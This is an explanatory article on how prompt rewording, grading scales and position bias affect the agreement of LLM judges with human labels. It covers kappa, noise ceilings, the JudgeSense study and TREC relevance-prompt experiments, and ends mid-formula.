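# How prompt wording and few-shot examples change the accuracy of LLM judges, and whether trained reward models do better

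## Judges, reward models and the measurement of agreement with people

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. It is usually a general-purpose model that a developer prompts with the material and some instructions, though researchers have trained some models, such as JudgeLM and Prometheus, specifically for judging. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and they trust a judge to the extent that its verdicts match human labels, the verdicts that people gave to the same items. The match is often mediocre. Researchers have tried to improve it by changing the prompt, and they have also asked whether a model trained on human labels would do better.

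### What a judge does, and three ways to change it

Some judges score one answer at a time. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues gave 54 models a question, a reference answer and a question-answering system's answer. The models scored the system's answer 0, 2 or 4 for no match, a partial match or an exact match with the reference. Other judges choose between two answers. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), by Chi, Hsu and colleagues, the judge receives a user's request and the code of two websites built to meet it, and has to name the one the user preferred. The instructions can be detailed. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff used a prompt that lists six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

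A developer who is unhappy with a judge can reword its instructions. Prompting with instructions alone is called zero-shot, and adding a few worked examples, each an item with the right verdict, makes it few-shot. Neither changes the model itself. The developer can instead train a reward model on human labels, which takes far more labels than few-shot prompting. Chi and colleagues describe the usual expectation that, with enough in-domain data (labels from the same kind of task and raters as the test), a trained reward model can beat an off-the-shelf judge and cost less to run.

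### The scalar reward model

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one request, with a label for the one people preferred. To build a scalar reward model, engineers usually take a language model and replace its text output with a single number, the score r. The model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score is its pick. (Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before a verdict, work differently.)

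The link between scores and preferences is a rule for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

Equal scores give 50%, a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible under this rule, which amounts to minimising the average of

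$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$

over all the pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

Each pair's effect on a training update is weighted by one minus the probability the model currently gives to the label. A pair with equal scores has weight 0.5, a pair that the model ranks against its label by 1 point has weight 0.73, and the weight keeps rising as the gap grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe this as an automatic emphasis on hard pairs, those with nearly equal scores. Some of the pairs ranked against their labels are mislabelled and the model's ranking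 is correct, so labelling mistakes also get large weights.

The rule uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. It therefore makes sense to test a reward model the same way as a judge, by counting how often it picks the answer people picked in pairs it has not seen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the rule's assumptions, which are that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), one number captures all of an answer's quality, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference who did the labelling. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. For example, if half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, no single score can represent both preferences.

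Reward models mainly supply the training signal for chat models and were not invented for evaluation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early example, on 33,000 prompts with compared answers.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the human label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two raters will match on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

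$\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$,

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual mix of verdicts. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a judge and a person each label 100 answers "good" or "bad" and agree on 80. If both say "good" half the time, chance alone produces 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If both say "good" 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.375. In this second case, a program that printed "good" for every answer would also reach 80% agreement with the person, but its kappa would be zero.

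Two judges can agree with people at nearly the same rate but have very different kappas, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of items with a kappa of 0.44, while Gemini-2.5-Pro matched it on 73.9% with a kappa of 0.27. The correction adds little when judges choose between two answers in shuffled order, because the labels split evenly between first and second place and kappa is twice the agreement minus 1. For example, an agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40.

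Percent agreement and kappa should be calculated on the same items if they are to be compared. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert verdicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they report 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. However, if the three possible verdicts (first, second, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties more likely explain the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out every item that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

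Correlation is a third, less strict measure. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low. Its scores rise and fall with the human scores, so the correlation could be 0.95 while kappa is 0.45.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that report agreement between LLM judges and medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Whether 83% is good depends on how often the experts agreed with each other.

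### The limit that noisy labels set

People disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. A judge cannot match every label when some labels contradict one another, so its highest possible agreement is below 100%. Researchers can estimate this maximum from how often people agree with one another.

For each item, call the verdict that most people would give the majority view, and suppose that any single vote matches it with probability q. Two people then agree in two cases: both vote with the majority (probability q × q), or both vote against it (probability (1 − q) × (1 − q)). So

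$\text{agreement between two people} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$.

The model of annotators behind this is standard. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses a more general form, with a separate error rate for each annotator. Two annotators disagree exactly when only one of them flips the true label.

If two people agree 70% of the time, q is about 0.82. The best possible judge would return the majority view on every item and still match a single person's vote only about 82% of the time. Agreement above that level is due to luck or a fault in the test.

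A judge that is exactly as noisy as a person would score 70% here, the same as one person against another. "As good as a human" is therefore a much lower bar than "as good as the labels allow". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. Its judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, which looks like a shortfall of 2 points. But 88.9% agreement implies a q of about 0.94, so a perfect judge could have scored 94%, and the shortfall is more like 7 points. (The human figure rests on only 90 comparisons, so neither number is precise.)

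For the same reason, a judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another. Han and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human experts on 1,994 items, while Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.813 against the same experts. This could happen if the judge is a little less noisy than a person, though Han and colleagues say such a judge may also be oversimplifying.

The gap is the difference between a judge's agreement with human labels and the highest agreement that the noise in those labels allows. Better prompts and more training data can only narrow this gap, because the rest of the shortfall from 100% agreement comes from noise in the labels.

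The 82% figure is an upper bound because the calculation assumed that q is the same for every item, which is never true. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the judge's performance closely followed how much the people agreed.

In an extreme mixture, everyone agrees on 40% of items (q = 1) and people split evenly on the other 60% (q = 0.5). Two people then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 70% overall. A perfect judge agrees with a person at the same rate, so its limit is 70%, not 82%. Because the agreement formula contains q squared, a few items with very high q raise human agreement by more than they raise the average q. Any real test set lies between the extremes, so when two people agree 70% of the time, the true limit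 is between 70% and 82%, and a judge at 68% has a gap of 2 to 14 points. Collecting several votes per item can narrow this range, which the formula alone cannot do.

The limit also depends on what counts as the label. A majority of three votes is less noisy than a single vote, so a judge can match it more often.

| Two people agree | Limit against single votes, unanimous and evenly split items mixed | Limit against single votes, all items equally hard | Limit against a majority of three, all items equally hard |
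|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A judge can seem to beat the limit on agreement if its score against the majority vote is compared with the limit for single votes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared arguments for persuasiveness agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, which puts the limit against single votes at 67%. The judge scored 72.0%, but this was against the majority vote, where the limit is higher.

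Other ways of estimating the limit give different answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that the average accuracy of a large pool of annotators cannot exceed the square root of their pairwise agreement. At 70% agreement the bound is 84%, slightly looser than 82%, but the proof works for any number of categories and assumes only that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) finds that the estimated ceiling depends substantially on the estimator, partly because disagreement mixes real ambiguity with mistakes. It recommends reporting a range unless a claim holds even at the unfavourable end, which seems right for judges too.

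Human ratings sometimes contain very little noise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators gave nearly identical ratings to 300 responses, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators. A judge that differs substantially from ratings this consistent is wrong about something.

### How many items a comparison needs

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. For an accuracy p measured on n items, the 95% margin is about

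$1.96 \times \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points on 200 items and about 1 point on 6,858, the number of website pairs that Chi and colleagues use. The formula roughly matches published error bars. For example, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports 69.2% plus or minus 9.4 for its panel of three judges on 100 items, and the formula gives plus or minus 9.0.

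A new prompt that raises a judge's score from 70% to 75% on 200 items may not be a real improvement, depending on how the experimenter ran the comparison. If each prompt was tested on a separate set of 200 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so a 5-point lead is weak evidence. If both prompts were tested on the same 200 items, chance variation in difficulty largely cancels, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Only the items that the judge gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other then help show which prompt is better. Suppose there are 20 such items, and the new prompt does better on 15. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4% of the time, so the same 5-point lead is now fairly good evidence.

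This way of counting is McNemar's test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applied it to language models that took a law school admission test twice, with the answer options shuffled the second time. GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 97.4% on 77 questions, a difference of one question. None of this protects an experimenter who tries many prompts on a small sample and keeps the best one, because part of that prompt's lead will usually be luck.

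### Position bias

A judge has position bias when its choice between two answers depends on which one comes first in the prompt. The usual check is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times is choosing by position. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is largest when the two answers are close in quality.

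An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is not always a sign of position bias. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes caused by repetition alone. After this correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024. The researchers conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from current LLM judges.

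That may be too optimistic. Norman and colleagues found large differences between judges in use this year. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first and second answers almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from an even split. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in the same test, yet *BayesJudge* (2026) found it strongly biased when it compared summaries. Its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever answer came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142 comparisons.

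Telling a judge to ignore the order does not reliably remove the bias. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in their prompt, and the older judges were still biased. The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Chi and colleagues report the mean accuracy across the two orders, so a judge that always chose the first website would score exactly 50%. Some experimenters instead count contradictory verdicts on a pair as a tie. Both methods require twice as many judgments.

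Unless the order of the answers is swapped, position bias can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues built on always shows the better answer first, which would have inflated the score of any judge that favors the first answer, so they shuffled the order. A scalar reward model avoids this problem because it scores each answer separately.

Stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when someone repeats or rewords the request. A judge can be perfectly stable and still be wrong every time. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 95.9% of its verdicts on pairs of answers, but picked the better answer in those pairs only 56% of the time.

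## Twenty-five judges asked the same question in different words

If rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning changes its verdict, the verdict depended partly on the phrasing. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 25 judges 880 human-labelled items, each under two instructions meant to be equivalent.

The items belong to four tasks. For factuality, the judge classifies a statement as correct or incorrect. For coherence, it rates a summary from 1 to 5. For relevance, it picks which of two passages better answers a search query about COVID-19. For preference, it picks the better of two chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

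The rewordings are small. For example, two factuality prompts contain exactly the same statement to judge, but one begins with "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and the other with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

Judges sometimes change their verdicts on an identical prompt, so Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each instruction twice, much as Lukassen and colleagues did in their test of position bias, and measured the

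cost of rewording = agreement across the two wordings − agreement with itself on identical text.

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 79.2% of summaries, and repeated its rating on identical text for 99.8%. Changing the wording therefore lowered its consistency by about 21 percentage points (0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206). The researchers ran all but one judge at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, though hosted models still vary a little at that setting.

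### The cost on each task

| Task | Items | Mean cost of rewording | Clearly larger than 0.02, with judges grouped by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (rating from 1 to 5) | 250 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality (yes or no) | 250 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference (A or B) | 130 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance (A or B) | 250 | −0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, and the last column shows the result of testing each mean against that threshold. They grouped the judges by vendor because models from one company share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, so a weakness shared by all seven should not count as seven separate pieces of evidence. All four tasks passed when the researchers treated every judge as independent, but preference narrowly failed when they grouped the judges. Its p-value of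 0.042 would pass as a single test, but not after a correction for testing four tasks.

The 0.02 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers chose it after seeing the first judge's results. At 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

Coherence also has more possible answers than the other tasks, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 into "low", the drop shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. It was still the largest of the four, but about 1.3 times the drop on factuality rather than three times. A different cut point would have given a different figure. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point.

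Two-way answers have the opposite problem, because they can hide a change. A judge that goes from nearly certain to barely convinced still answers "yes". The small losses on relevance and preference may therefore mean either that judges are consistent on those tasks or that two-way answers are too coarse to show the change.

The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of task. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332, a spread of 0.270. The spread between judges was 0.12 to 0.13 on each of the other three tasks. The typical judge's loss differed by 0.146 between its best and worst tasks.

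### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

The subtraction works well for judges that nearly always give the same rating when a prompt is repeated, but it can mislead for the others. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same coherence rating for 62.8% of summaries across wordings and for 63.0% on identical text. The difference, −0.002, is the smallest of any judge on that task. But the judge changed more than a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same, which left less agreement for a new wording to reduce.

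The algebra is short. Suppose that a judge gives verdict $k$ to an item with probability $p_k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ under the second. Two answers under different wordings then match with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two answers under the same wording match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$, and the average of those is the judge's agreement with itself. Subtracting gives

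$\text{expected cost} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$.

If a judge always answers "yes" under one wording and always "no" under the other, its self-agreement on that item falls from 100% on identical text to 0% across wordings, a change of −1, which is the largest possible drop. If a judge answers "yes" 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second, its usual verdict also reverses, but its self-agreement falls only from 58% to 42%, a change of −0.16.

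The formula also means that the expected change can never be positive, so a loss on all four tasks is unsurprising and only its size matters.

To limit the problem, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded a judge's result on a task from the averages if the judge repeated its own answer less than 90% of the time. This removed 11 of 98 results, six of them on coherence. With all 98 included, the average effect on coherence would have been −0.158, and the averages for the other three tasks would have changed by 0.005 or less.

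The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time inside an agent harness, software that usually lets a model carry out longer jobs. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, the verdicts became much less stable, with agreement across wordings falling from 79.2% to 56.0%. But agreement on identical text fell even further, from 99.8% to 68.4%, so the measured loss of agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Across the four tasks, this loss shrank by 40% to 86%. A developer who measures a judge through a direct connection and then runs it in a harness should measure it again there.

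Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that size did not predict stability after they subtracted each model's own noise. On factuality the three lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044. On relevance they lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so the middle model did best. But the smaller models were noisier, and before the subtraction, agreement across wordings rises with size on all four tasks. On preference it goes from 76.9% to 86.9% to 95.4%. Part of this is formatting, since the smallest model failed to give a readable verdict in 11% of its preference calls and the researchers count those failures as disagreement. For someone who runs each item once, the largest of the three models is the most stable.

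### What a flip means for accuracy

None of this measures accuracy, because the cost of rewording ignores the human labels. On a yes/no task, though, flips and accuracy have a simple connection. When a judge gives opposite verdicts on one item, exactly one of them matches the label. Each flip therefore makes one wording right and the other wrong, and

difference in accuracy = (items only the first wording gets right − items only the second gets right) / all items.

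Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 29 of the 250 factuality items (11.6%). If its verdicts under the first wording were right on all 29, that wording was 11.6 points more accurate than the second. If the flips split 15 to 14, the two accuracies differ by one item, or 0.4 points. The flip rate is therefore only the maximum possible difference in accuracy. If each flip were equally likely to favor either wording, a difference of more than about 4 points would be unusual.

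Flips aren't necessarily random, because a wording can make a judge more likely to say "yes". Half of the factuality statements are true and half are false, so extra "yes" verdicts would tend to raise accuracy on the true ones and lower it on the false ones. On a test set with only true statements, they would raise accuracy by the full flip rate.

JudgeSense cannot show which case applies to a particular pair of instructions. It used ten pairs of wordings for each task and gave each item only one pair, so each comparison of two instructions covers about 25 factuality items. An experimenter has to run both wordings on all the items to find out which is more accurate.

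The flip rate sets a minimum for a judge's average error, because one of the two verdicts on every flipped item is wrong. A judge that flips on 11.6% of items therefore has an average error of at least 5.8% over the two wordings. For coherence, however, both verdicts can be wrong. A judge that moves from 3 to 4 when the experts gave a 5 has flipped without any change in its accuracy. The best judge matched the experts' coherence ratings on 45.2% of summaries, while a program that always answered "4" would have matched them on 34.8%.

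*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how flips can cancel out. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts and then repeat the comparison. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 105 prompts. Of these, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. The experiment had no human labels and didn't reword the judge's prompt between runs, but flips caused by rewording can cancel out in the same way. Such flips hardly affect a ranking of two models, but they matter to someone who uses the individual verdicts as training labels, because about a fifth of those labels would have been different on another run.

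The changes do not always cancel out. When Yorke told the judge to give its verdict without reasoning first, and dropped several other instructions at the same time, 41.6% of outcomes changed and the score fell by 4.1 points. Most of the changed outcomes became ties.

### Limits of the experiment, and the OpenAI judges it left out

The biggest doubt about JudgeSense is whether the paired instructions mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that neither asks the reverse question. They did not have people, or an independent model, judge whether the meanings match. They print all twenty instructions, and the five for coherence are nearly interchangeable. Each asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and defines the two ends of the scale in the same words. Any differences in meaning among these five seem too small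 to explain a loss of 18 points.

The human-labelled items are also easier than many real ones. For the preference task, the researchers kept only pairs on which a clear majority of human voters agreed. Yorke found that flips concentrate on close calls. When she repeated her comparison, 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those where the judge had strongly preferred one answer. Developers with many close pairs will therefore probably see more flips than the preference figures show. All the prompts are also in English.

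The benchmark's history is another reason for some caution. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written directly into the program, although the paper described them as taken from existing benchmarks. The right answer always came first in the pairs, so a judge that always chose "A" looked perfect. One factuality instruction asked whether the text contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so a judge that correctly answered both this instruction and one with the usual meaning was marked inconsistent. From tests of three Anthropic models, the researchers had concluded that the task matters more than the judge, a claim they have since retracted. They disclose these faults and others they found while rebuilding the benchmark, and they have released every verdict for others to check.

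None of the 25 judges is an OpenAI model. The researchers had planned to reach the GPT models through a subscription harness instead of the paid interface, but left them out because they could not see the harness's sampling settings. They also dropped two of OpenAI's open models because the free service hosting them was too slow. Three smaller or differently designed studies partly fill the gap.

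In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. These runs used a temperature of 1, a common default. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of these differences.

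He then tried a second wording on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, or 25%. This is weak evidence about wording. With 20 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Yagubyan estimates that the majority verdict from 20 runs differs from the 50-run verdict about 3% of the time, so chance could explain roughly one of the five changes. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step and dropped the first prompt's list of criteria, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

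Yorke's experiment is larger and compares each prompt change with reruns of the unchanged prompts. Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 points more than the reruns did. But that instruction changes what the judge should value, so a good judge should respond to it. GPT-4.1 changed 18% to 21% of its outcomes on a rerun when it reasoned before its verdict, and only 2% to 7% when it gave the verdict alone. JudgeSense asks for the verdict alone, so its high rates of self-agreement may not hold for judges that reason first.

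*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing pure rewording on an OpenAI model. Five models, including GPT-4o, judged with an original prompt and four paraphrases of it. People rated the paraphrases 76 out of 100 for asking the same thing. On identical prompts, the models' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40, and GPT-4o's was 0.42. People who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

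These losses look much worse than those in JudgeSense, partly because kappa is a harsher measure than agreement and partly because the paraphrases were looser. One prompt has the judge decide whether a reply is understandable, and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a slightly stricter standard. Some of the drop is probably a real response to a different question, though the human result suggests that most of it is not.

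### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artefact of scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompts, and scored most of the answers both by a rigid method and with an LLM judge. The rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options on multiple-choice questions, and applied fixed rules to the text on the others. One such rule gives "fifty years" only half the credit when the reference answer is "50 years". The LLM judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

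On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. Three students checked 3,600 of the answers, and their majority verdicts agreed with the judge's with a kappa of 0.92. Rule-based scoring can be as steady as the judge if the rules are good enough, as it was on mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions.

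This is convincing evidence about the tested models. But Hua and colleagues reworded those models' prompts and kept the judge's instructions fixed, so they did not measure how rewording affects the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point in reply. If LLM judges are to replace rigid scoring because they can handle variation, someone has to check how much variation the judges add. The judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment also had an easier task, since comparing an answer with a reference takes less judgement than rating a summary for coherence.

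The two results are compatible, then, but the criticism of rigid scoring could still apply to JudgeSense. Its program accepts only the permitted labels and counts anything else as disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues go too far when they say that how strictly answers are read cannot inflate their estimates, on the grounds that the permitted answers are few and fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33% of relevance prompts under one wording and 12% under the other, and much of its apparent sensitivity on that task is a formatting failure. The researchers recognise this and exclude the result. Unreadable answers were much rarer elsewhere. On coherence, they made up no more than 0.8% of any judge's calls, and on factuality no more than 5% for any judge included in the average, with most at zero. Formatting can therefore explain very little of the loss on the two tasks that passed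 the 0.02 threshold.

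## Seventy-two relevance prompts and three grading scales

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often rewording the prompt changes a judge's verdicts. Other researchers have run different prompts on the same items and compared the verdicts with human labels to measure how the prompt affects accuracy.

Rewording a prompt still leaves the judge with the same material, the same criteria and the same answers to pick from. Using a different grading scale, adding a criterion, allowing ties or telling the judge more about what the user wanted changes the question. A different verdict is then not necessarily a mistake, and the old human labels may no longer be the right ones to check against. For example, if people had to choose between two answers but the judge may call a tie, every tie counts as a disagreement, even on pairs that split the human voters almost evenly.

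Changing the answer options also changes how easy it is to agree. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, agreement between judges and people rose by about 20 points when the partial-credit grade was dropped, leaving two grades instead of three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but much of the gain may come simply from having fewer grades. Agreement was measured with macro F1, which gives each grade equal weight. If the grades are equally common, random guessing scores about 33% with three grades and 50% with two.

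### Seventy-two prompts for judging search results

TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations, employs people to grade how relevant documents are to a query. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts for an LLM to judge relevance instead. Each wrote one prompt for a yes/no verdict, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the more relevant of two passages. All the people had published research on search and had used language models in their own code. Arabzadeh and Clarke dropped the prompts of three people and three models as unusable, which left 72 of the 90.

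They ran these prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B and compared the verdicts with TREC's labels from 2020 and 2021. When a judge compared two passages, it saw them in both orders and got credit only if it chose the one with the higher human grade each time. Guessing at random would score 25%, and always choosing the first passage would score zero.

The table gives the average for each group of prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets.

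| Judge | Who wrote the prompts | Yes/no (kappa) | Grade 0–3 (kappa) | Pairs (% agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.03) | 85 (about 2 or less) |
| GPT-4o | People | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.22 (0.03) | 58 (37) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Models | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.04) | 44 (26) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | People | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.05) | 33 (27) |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.06) | 57 (12) |
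| Mistral 7B | People | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.07) | 44 (27) |

Prompts written by models did better with every judge, by about 0.15 on the yes/no task and by 11 to 27 points on pairs. They had no consistent advantage on grades.

The human-written prompts varied enormously, and a few bad ones could explain their lower averages, so the averages don't show that the typical person writes worse prompts. Suppose that eight of the twelve human prompts for pairs scored 85% with GPT-4o, like the model-written ones, and the other four scored zero. The average would be 57% and the standard deviation 40 points, close to the reported 58% and 37. A score near zero is worse than guessing, so it would suggest that the judge chose by position or gave answers that the scoring program could not read. Some prompts produced wordy replies that Arabzadeh and Clarke had to clean up.

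The paper describes grading as the task most sensitive to the prompt, and yes/no verdicts and pairwise comparisons as the least. Its figures show the reverse for prompts written by people. Kappa for grades hardly changed in absolute terms, though for Llama and Mistral it was so close to zero that it could not fall much. The variation is large only relative to those tiny averages, which may be the basis for the paper's claim.

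Whether the judge or the prompt matters more depends on the quality of the prompts. The published averages and variances allow a rough calculation of how much of the variation in agreement comes from the choice of judge:

| Who wrote the prompts | Yes/no | Grade 0–3 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40% | 78% | 52% |
| People | 3% | 71% | 10% |

The remainder comes from the prompt and from differences between the two years of data. For grades, the judge matters most. For the other two tasks, the human-written prompts vary so much that the effect of the judge is hard to see. The comparison of judges is not quite fair, because Arabzadeh and Clarke saved money by running GPT-4o on a sample with up to ten documents per grade for each query, but ran the other two on every document for the yes/no and graded tasks. Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so some of the difference between judges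 may come from the sample.

No prompt from the 24 writers was consistently best across all three judges. For graded judgments, Arabzadeh and Clarke also tried UMBRELA, an open reproduction of the prompt behind Microsoft Bing's relevance judge, and it did well with all three. UMBRELA breaks relevance into parts, such as how trustworthy a passage is and how well it matches the query's intent. They suggest that this keeps a judge from relying on its own definition of relevance, but they did not test this explanation.

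The 72 prompts differ in criteria as well as phrasing, because the writers worked from one description of each task but were free to explain relevance in their own way.

### The same rubric with a rude or polite introduction

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They gave eight judges 3,498 query-passage pairs from TREC and kept the grading rubric and answer format identical to the byte. They changed only the text around the rubric, using five levels of politeness with three versions of each. One of the rudest versions reads "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations."

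Tone usually made little difference. In 12 of the 16 comparisons between a neutral tone and one of the two extremes, kappa changed by 0.013 or less. The choice of judge mattered far more, since kappa under the neutral wording ranged from 0.33 to 0.50. (Zhang and Li's kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with the figures above.)

DeepSeek V4 Flash was the clearest exception. Its kappa rose by about 0.05 when the prompt was either very rude or very deferential. Zhang and Li attribute this to strictness. Let Δ be the judge's average score under the neutral wording minus the average human score, and let D be the change in the judge's average under another wording. The new wording changes the distance between the two averages by

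$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta|$.

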